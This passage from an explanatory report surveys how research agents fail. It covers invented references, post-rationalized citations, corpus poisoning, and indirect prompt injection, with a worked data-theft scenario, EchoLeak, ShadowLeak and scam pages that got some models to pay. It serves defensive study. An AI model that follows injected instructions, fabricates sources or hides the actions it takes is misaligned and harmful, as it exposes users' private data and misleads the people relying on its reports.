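Low recall can have different causes. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the agent's input did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes. MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which a reader cannot look up. A better citation format would fix those errors but would not help TrajectoryKit, where 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit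 still scored about as well as MS-Agent on a general measure of report quality, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the problem.

### Invented references

Models without search often make up references. *BizSage* (2026) cites earlier studies that found rates of 14% to 95%. Search greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because a model can still write a URL that was not in its results. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 invented some of the URLs it returned as evidence for the BrowseComp-Plus answers.

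*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten systems, most now superseded. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see which pages had once existed. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, which gave rates of 3% to 13%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

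The two deep research agents together had a higher rate of invented links than the eight simpler search systems (10.7% against 4.8%), but this was due to one product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode cited 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be allowed to cite only pages it has visited. A harness can enforce such a rule by removing any link that does not appear in the tool results.

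A reference can also be real but irrelevant. *BizSage*, which describes a business research system, reports only five invented references in a competing system's output, but about 40% of that system's valid references came from unrelated fields.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A model can write a claim from memory and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper defines a citation as correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that states this without having relied on it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

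They tested for this with Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of a cited claim, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage that does not support the claim.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its context.
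4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same claim.

The added words contain no new evidence, so a model that cites the passage it used should keep its original citation. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it came from a random document. Both figures cover only cases in which the original claim appeared again in the new answer. Command R+ may be especially prone to this behaviour because it normally writes an answer without citations and then a second version with them.

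Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control. They measured how much more often the model cited a passage because of the planted words:

$$P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

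The planted words attracted 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 3% on a set that used other web pages. The control, which omits the planted words, matters most for passages the model had already cited for a different claim. Planting words in these passages appeared to work up to 90% of the time if any later citation counted, but the model cited them every time without the planted words. The 2024 experiment's 55% rate for such passages could be inflated for the same reason if it counted citations that belonged to other claims.

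Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as about one unfaithful citation in seven, but that rate applies when somebody has planted matching words in a passage. The rate in ordinary answers could be higher, because a model may answer from memory and still ignore the planted words, or lower, because ordinary passages seldom contain such convenient wording. The altered passage also contains some of the claim's words, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction to answer from the passages.

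Search-R1 and two similar agents were trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning for correct answers. They followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, and one did so slightly more often on one set of questions. The study could have detected a change of about seven points. However, the researchers gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

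A reader cannot detect post-rationalization by opening the cited page. The page about Berlin states the same fact whether the model took it from there or from its training data. Even in the cartoon example, a reader would find the answer's own words on the page. This may not matter to someone who only needs a source for the fact, but it matters more when the evidence is mixed. If a model's training data contained an old dosage, the model might cite the one retrieved page that agrees with it and disregard three newer pages that do not. A reader who checked the citation would find that it supports the claim, but would not learn about the newer pages.

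### Quoting the exact text

One remedy is to have the agent save the exact words that support each claim and show them beside the citation, so the reader does not have to search a long document. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear on the page, which takes very little computation. Some hosted search tools already return short excerpts. A quotation can still mislead when taken out of context, as happened with 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's.

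Hirsch and colleagues tested a related change in AI-Q: they gave the orchestrator exact extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while report quality stayed about the same. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised recall almost as much, to 69.6%, and precision to 91.0%.

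The 5.2-point gain in recall could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points if the two scores are independent. Either change is easy to try, and the instruction takes only a line in the prompt.

### Checking claims with an entailment model

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage implies the claim. It may be a small classifier or a general language model with suitable instructions. Checking an answer with 50 statements, 20 sources and 60 citations takes 60 runs if the model tests each citation, and 1,000 if it compares every statement with every source. The larger check can also find a better source for a badly cited claim.

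Automated judges agree with people only moderately well. Hirsch and colleagues' automated method gave 76% of 50 sentences the same error label as people did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit compared the judge's decisions with people's on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.62.

Judges can also apply different standards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instructs judges to accept a citation if it supports some key points of the statement. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, a citation failed if any of the facts were missing from the page or uncertain. If an answer gives the bridge's opening date and its cost, a page with only the date passes the first test and fails the second. Precision scores from studies with different judges are therefore not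 comparable.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a score. Suppose that sources support 80% of an answer's claims, and the judge is right 85% of the time about both supported and unsupported ones. It will report support for

$$0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.71$$

or 71% of the claims. The error changes direction when support is rare. With true support at 20%, the same judge would report 29%. An auditor can correct for this by having people label a sample and measuring both error rates, but 50 or 100 labels give only a rough estimate.

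### A separate verification pass

A system can also check its answer before the user sees it and remove or correct the claims that fail. With the judge from the example above, removing them would cut 29 claims from an answer of 100, of which 17 would be unsupported and 12 supported. Of the 71 left, 68 would be supported, raising the supported share from 80% to 96%. Removing claims may be worthwhile for medical advice, but a researcher who needs a complete list might prefer to see the 29 doubtful claims with a warning.

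Correcting unsupported claims preserves more of the answer than deleting them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into single facts, traces each one to a source and corrects those that fail. This takes more model calls and delays the answer. If the same model writes and checks the claims, it may repeat its misreading of a source.

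The simplest check tests only whether links work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 0.4% to 1.8% of links in the final answers were probably invented, so "under 2%" is a safer summary. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment.

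Part of the improvement may come from citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave 11 per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the researchers' main test. The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

None of these checks can show whether the model used the page it cites. Khan and Bhuyan propose training models to do so by adding words from a model's answer to a passage it didn't cite, then penalising the model if its citation moves to that passage. They have not tested the idea, and a model could learn to ignore words added to the end of a passage while still choosing its sources after writing the answer.

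## False and manipulative content in search results

An answer can pass every citation check and still be false, because someone may have written the cited page to mislead. Corpus poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents where a retriever will find them. Some of these documents contain instructions for the agent, which is a separate kind of attack, but a false claim alone can do harm.

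### What a planted document has to do

A false document changes the answer only if the retriever returns it and the model believes it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{returned})$$

A document that reaches the results 90% of the time, and convinces the model in half of those cases, succeeds 45% of the time.

Suppose someone wants the firm's agent to say that Jane Pryce was head of purchasing when the firm signed with Ashdown Paper on 3 June 2014. She took the job on 16 June. They could save a note in the shared files titled "Head of purchasing when the firm signed with Ashdown Paper". The title repeats the words the agent is likely to search for, so both BM25 and a dense retriever would probably rank the note highly. The rest of the note could look like a staff record that gives the wrong starting date for Pryce.

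*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes itself as the first attack of this kind on RAG. It planted five texts for each target question in a database of millions of texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer up to 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

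An attacker who can guess the query can sometimes get a page into the results easily. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), mostly Google employees, planted four kinds of page in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. Pages that repeated the query's words in the title, opened with a summary written for the query, or hid the words in indexed metadata reached BM25's top ten every time. Near copies of a genuine abstract did so 76% of the time. Planted pages face far more competition on the live web.

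### Whether more searching helps

An agent that keeps searching after finding a false page may find accurate pages that contradict it, or more pages from the same attacker. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, had a language model write documents supporting it, and added these to the sources the agents searched.

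Two open-source agents, each run with three different models, never reached the false conclusion without the planted documents. With one planted document, they adopted it in an average of 54.7% of reports. Adding more documents made little difference, as the average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. The number of documents mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

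Later research seems to weaken a false document's influence. When the document was present before the research began, the open-source agents still adopted its conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Part of this difference may instead arise because an early document can drop out when an agent condenses its notes.

All three models had rejected these documents when Zhu and colleagues asked them to check each one directly. A model can therefore recognise a false document in a focused check and still rely on it when writing a long report. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents with a single false document that states a direct answer. Adopting that answer was associated with shorter searches and fewer records read. Searching less may make an agent more likely to adopt the answer, but an agent that believes it has the answer also has little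 reason to keep looking.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, compared repeated searching with a single search. They mixed pages promoting invented brands into 72,039 real web pages and asked models for product recommendations. Two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, recommended the invented brands less often when they could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open, even on questions where the planted pages turned up in both setups. However, they were hardly any better at explaining why the evidence was unreliable than they were with a single search.

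The same study tested ten models against increasingly convincing pages. The simplest pages just asserted that the brand was good, while the most elaborate added ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. The table shows how often an agent that had seen an invented brand went on to recommend it, with an ordinary prompt and with one that urged caution:

| Model | Assertion, ordinary prompt | Added evidence, ordinary prompt | Assertion, cautious prompt | Added evidence, cautious prompt |
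|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 51.0% | 28.6% | 38.8% |

The percentages suggest that each figure covers only about 60 questions, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Calling something "worth considering" also counted as a recommendation, which is a low bar. Still, the averages show that apparent corroboration sways models, and that caution helps but doesn't solve the problem.

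Repeated searching probably dilutes a false claim only if enough accurate pages address it. An agent that reads a false date for the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge will find the correct date on almost any other page about it. But if someone makes up a product, independent sites have no reason to write about it, so a search for its name returns only the pages that person planted. The agent would have to treat the lack of independent sources as a warning.

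Repeated searches can also keep returning the same poisoned page. According to Bi and colleagues' summary, the attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) exploits this by using attacker-controlled content on user-written pages that agents retrieve repeatedly.

### Manipulated pages on the open web

Businesses have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the similar practice of adjusting content to influence answers written by AI systems. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, such as making a product page clearer, but it becomes poisoning when the content is false.

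Bi and colleagues recount that in March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a BBC investigation also found that misleading pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots.

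These cases show that manipulation can work, but failed attempts rarely make the news. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment with both successes and failures. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Most of their posts on other topics had no such effect. The made-up concept may have succeeded because, like a made-up product, it had no competing pages.

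*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of commercial AI search systems, found that rewriting an existing page barely changed its position in generated rankings. Putting a well-known brand's name on the page seemed to work much better. This makes it harder for unknown sellers to raise their rank through clever copywriting, but it also rewards impersonation.

Many unreliable pages exist to earn advertising money or sales commissions rather than to target AI systems, but an agent may cite them anyway. A study reported by Fortune (2024) found that large-scale spam of this kind got past every search engine it examined, and its researchers expected generative AI to further blur the line between spam and honest content. Language models also make false corroboration easy to produce. Zhu and colleagues generated 5,933 usable false documents for their 100 tasks, in the style of research papers,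 news articles, blogs and social media posts. A government or political campaign could likewise spread propaganda by publishing one story on many sites that AI systems are likely to search.

Google now counts attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. Southern notes that the company has not said how it will enforce the rule. Enforcement is likely to be hardest on forums, where a planted recommendation can look like a real customer's opinion.

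### Malicious results for coding agents

A false installation page can do more harm than a false product review because it can put malware on someone's computer. Coding agents are exposed to this risk because they search for error messages and software packages and may run the commands they find.

In November 2026, AIR Research Lab published the WebSec Benchmark, which sent 4,719 coding queries to each of eight search services, including Brave, Exa, Perplexity and Tavily. The queries covered ordinary tasks such as fixing errors and choosing software libraries. Faisal (2026), in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*, reports that 534 searches returned content already known to be malicious. That is 1.4% of the 37,752 searches. Rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

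A rate of 1.4% adds up over a long task. If searches were independent, an agent that made 50 of them would have about an even chance of seeing at least one malicious result:

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 0.51$$

Searches within one task usually concern the same software, so the actual risk is probably lower for most tasks and much higher for a few.

Some of the pages imitated the names of real packages or documentation sites. Others were on abandoned domains that still ranked well and that someone had bought and filled with malicious content. One page, built to rank first for searches about cryptocurrency projects, led to a download that the lab linked to known malware campaigns. The lab also counted pages with hidden instructions, so the benchmark does not measure false content alone.

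The lab belongs to AIR Security, which sells a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The company benefits if developers consider search results dangerous, and it has not released the queries or the scanner that others would need to check its figures. It wrote the queries itself, based on 850 recorded coding sessions chosen because they involved the most searching. The benchmark measured what the services returned, so it does not show how often an agent would have installed anything.

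### Judging the source

A harness can remove suspicious pages before the model reads them. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier that scores each page on its relevance to the query, signs of search spam such as repeated keywords, and how likely it is to contain instructions. The system drops pages above a threshold and replaces them with the next results. With BM25, this lowered the share of planted pages that reached the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8% and removed about 0.6% of genuine results.

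This would probably work less well against purely false content, because every planted page in the test contained instructions for the classifier to detect. Using the spam signs alone kept the share at 14.4%, averaged over three retrievers, but lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.11 from an average of 0.47. A different threshold might balance the two better. Zhou and colleagues also fixed their planted pages in advance, while a real attacker could rewrite a page until it passed.

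Moving a doubtful page down the search results is not enough to stop agents from accepting its claims. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents were at the top of the results and in 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

A page's apparent authority is also a poor guide to its accuracy, because an attacker can imitate an authoritative source. Documents in the style of a research paper misled the open-source agents in 61.0% of reports, while social media posts did so in 37.5%. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the document named a prestigious institution and in 8% when it named an obscure one. Gemini's scepticism of obscure institutions is useful against careless spam, but an attacker can avoid it by naming a prestigious one.

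Signals that a page's author does not control, such as who owns the site and how long they have owned it, are better for judging whether to trust the page. A long history can still mislead if someone has bought an abandoned domain. For a narrow subject, a developer can limit the search to a list of trusted sites. Leaving out all user-generated content would stop attacks that rely on forum posts, but forums are sometimes the only place where people describe a fault or its repair.

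### Checking with independent sources

Agents rarely check a suspicious claim without prompting. Bi and colleagues measured how often agents that had seen an invented brand searched for independent evidence about it and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. They did both in about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the cautious one. The cautious prompt also added 1.8 tool calls per question, raised token use by about a quarter, and made the answers slightly less useful.

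The sources also have to be independent. Five reviews that repeat one press release are no better evidence than the press release. To check a product, an agent could look for a company registration or a retailer that stocks it. For the Ashdown question, it could compare the suspicious note with the payroll, which fewer people can edit.

Zhu and colleagues tried two checks on one of their agents. The first was a prompt telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found independent support. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either check, the agent adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. The prompt alone lowered the rate to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent alone lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both gave the lowest rate for two models, including 15% for one of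 them, but for the third it was worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same poisoned sources, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages go into one context, a false one can change how the model reads the others, for instance by claiming that older staff records contain a mistake. RobustRAG, a method from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a false passage can change only the answer based on it, and then combines the answers.

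Suppose the agent already knows the contract's date and asks who was head of purchasing on 3 June 2014. The search returns five honest passages. Some of them name Martin Cole, who is the right answer, and the rest do not mention the post, so they cast no vote. A planted note naming Jane Pryce then takes the place of one of the five. In the worst case, it pushes out a passage that named Cole:

| Original passages naming Cole | Votes for Cole after planting | Votes for Pryce | Result |
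|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Cole |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Cole |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Pryce |

In general, let $c$ be the number of honest votes for the right answer and $s$ the number for the most popular wrong one. An attacker who plants $m$ passages can remove up to $m$ right votes and add $m$ wrong ones, so the right answer is certain to win only if

$$c - m > s + m \quad\text{and so}\quad c - s > 2m$$

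When each of the five retrieved passages counts as one vote, one planted passage cannot overturn a lead of three, but two can overturn any lead that isn't unanimous. The five texts per question in *PoisonedRAG* could fill all five places and make the wrong answer unanimous.

The harness could require at least two votes before it accepts an answer. The agent would then abstain in the last two rows of the table instead of risking the wrong name. It would also abstain whenever a true answer appears in only one document, which is common in a firm's own files.

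Voting also takes five model calls instead of one, and it does not suit questions whose answers depend on combining several documents. The full Ashdown question would need one vote on the contract's date and another on the head of purchasing. If a false date won the first vote, the second vote would rely on it.

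## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

A planted page can change what an agent does as well as what it answers. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent reads content that contains instructions and follows them, for instance by looking up a contract and emailing it to a stranger. The attacker never talks to the agent and only has to place text where the agent will read it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who tries to make the model break its rules.

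### One sequence of tokens

The record that the harness sends to the model before each run is one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where the developer's instructions, the user's question and each search result begin. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the parts, and that the model processes a sentence from a web page through the same mechanism as a sentence from its user. Training can make a model more likely to follow the user's instructions than the page's, but nothing in the sequence enforces that priority.

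Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Someone could type a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program would paste it into its own command and run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that language models have no such separate channel. The security firm Preamble privately reported the weakness in language models to OpenAI in May 2022, and four months later the researcher Simon Willison named it after SQL injection.

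A model can't complete some tasks if it ignores everything in a document that might affect its actions. In one task from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security, the agent has to pay a bill saved as a file. It needs the amount and account number from that file, but should ignore any instruction there to make a second payment to someone else. A person who knows what a bill is for would find this easy, but the model has to work out from the text which details belong to the bill. An attacker can write the text so that the second payment looks like part of it.

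*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first full account of the indirect form. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process untrusted pages to running untrusted code on a computer, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page a user had open, including text the user could not see. The paper gives examples rather than success rates, but it anticipated most of what followed. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that a model under an attacker's influence might run further searches for evidence to support the attacker's claim, which would make its answer look better researched.

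### From a planted page to an unwanted action

Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent whether Ashdown Paper's prices are still competitive. The agent can search the web, search the firm's files and send email. An attack could go like this:

1. Someone who wants to know what the firm pays publishes a page about paper prices. Part of its text, which browsers do not display, instructs AI agents to find the firm's supply contracts and email the prices to an outside address.
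2. The agent searches for current paper prices, and the search engine returns the page.
3. The harness adds the text of the page to the model's context, including the part that people can't see.
4. The model follows the instructions. It writes a call to the file-search tool and then a call to the email tool.
5. The harness checks that each call has the right format and runs it.
6. The model answers the employee's question with an accurate price comparison and does not mention the email.

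Only the fourth step differs from a normal run. The harness checks the form of a call but has no record of which sentence in the context prompted it, so an email the attacker wanted looks the same as one the employee wanted. The citations in the answer may all be correct. To notice the theft, the employee would have to read the list of tool calls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such lists as too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

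The attack can also fail if the page never appears in the results, the model ignores the instructions, or the agent has no way to send email.

### What makes harm possible

In June 2025, Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". As Rijo summarises them, the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. In the example, the private data is the firm's contracts, the untrusted content is the web page, and the agent can send information out through the email tool. This theft would not work if any one of these conditions were missing.

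Of the three conditions, a way to send data out is the easiest to overlook. An agent with no email tool can still open a web address, and whoever runs that site receives the address, along with any data written into it. A search query likewise reaches the company that runs the search engine. Even a chat window can leak data if it automatically loads an image from an address in the model's answer. An agent that searches both a firm's files and the open web may therefore meet all three conditions, even if its developer thinks of it as read-only.

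If an agent reads untrusted text and can spend money, delete files or run commands, injected instructions can cause damage even when the agent has no access to secrets an attacker could steal.

### Web pages, email, code and memory

The main entry points differ in what an attacker needs and in how long the instructions can last:

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | How long the instructions can last |
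|---|---|---|
| Web page | A page that ranks well for a likely search, or space on someone else's page | Until the page changes or the search engine drops it |
| Email or shared file | The victim's address, or permission to share a file | Until someone deletes the message or file |
| Code repository | A way to post a comment, propose a change or publish a package | Until a maintainer removes the text |
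| Stored memory | An agent that saves text from one of the other sources | Until someone deletes the saved entry, even if the original page is gone |

By posting a review or seller listing, an attacker can add text to a site that already ranks well instead of having to get a new page to rank. Attackers can also put instructions in images, which many models read. Rijo describes a shopping test in StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark, in which researchers changed only a product's image. The agent then chose that product 76.67% of the time, up from 10%.

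An attacker's email only has to match something the recipient later asks the agent about, rather than outrank the whole web, and the attacker can choose its subject to make a match more likely. The email also arrives in a system that holds private messages and files, so two of the three conditions are met from the start.

Coding agents, which may be able to run commands, read comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes that outsiders can often write.

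An injection can outlast the session in which the agent read it, because some agents save notes that the harness loads into new conversations. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint described how hidden text on a web page can become a stored "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in an unrelated task, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The three conditions then don't have to hold at the same time. The agent could pick up the instructions from a public page when it has no access to private data, and act on them a month later when it has access to the user's mailbox. By then the note may be hard to trace to its source.

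### Demonstrations on real products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack got past a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on where images could come from.

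In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, though Copilot still had to retrieve the email during its normal work. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

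EchoLeak shows that the attack could work on a widely used product, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation of it against customers. Greshake and colleagues had already shown attacks on Bing Chat in 2023. Reddy and Gujral undersell that earlier work when they describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the agent's servers, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring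 its own machines might not see it. No victims are known, but attacks could have gone unnoticed.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The attacks ranged from a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to poisoned memory. The company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome and start one of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The fault was in ordinary software that did not check whether a click was genuine, so the attack needed no instructions in a document and could have worked even if the model resisted every injection.

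### Attempts on the open web

Researchers developed the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns by scammers whose pages Zscaler found on the web.

The first used a page that looked like documentation for a Python software library and ranked well in searches for it. Hidden text and metadata presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error message, with a link for paying by card. The page also accepted payment in cryptocurrency, about 0.0012 ether. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen a small sum to avoid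 fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits.

The scammers' wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested and may have come from an earlier scam. Even a payment of the right amount would not have proved that the victim was an agent, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options.

In the second campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as official when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the copy was the only page supplied.

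Zscaler concludes that the tests show "measurable real-world impact", but tests in a sandbox can't show that. They also don't show how much the hidden instructions contributed, because Zscaler does not report testing the same pages without them. A model might have paid because it believed a false claim about a licence, or accepted the copy because it looked like DeBank. The campaigns are good evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but not that any agent outside a laboratory has lost money to it.

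### How tests count a success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, made this measurable with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as booking a hotel, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to a particular account. Every user task in a setting goes with every attacker's goal in that setting:

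$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

The 97 user tasks produce 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether the money left the bank. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge, because the injected text could influence that model too.

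AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. An agent that refused to read any email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless as an assistant. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

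Other tests count attack success differently. Rijo cites a Meta benchmark in which simple, human-written injections partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases. If an agent starts to follow an attacker's instructions and then gets stuck, the attack would count as a success in that benchmark but not in AgentDojo.

The number of attempts also matters. Hofer and colleagues used one language model to write and improve attacks on another, and tested them on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. About 5% of the attacks on GPT-5 succeeded. By a second measure, at least one of four attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. The two figures must be based on different definitions of an attempt, because four attempts that each succeed 5% of the time would include a success in at most 20% of cases. Attacks tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5.

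### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest recent comparison, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, was a public contest on the platform of the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The study's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the contest hid the models' names from participants.

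Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack was much higher, at 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

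Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted better, unlike in the 2024 AgentDojo results. Across all 13 models, capability and resistance were only weakly related.

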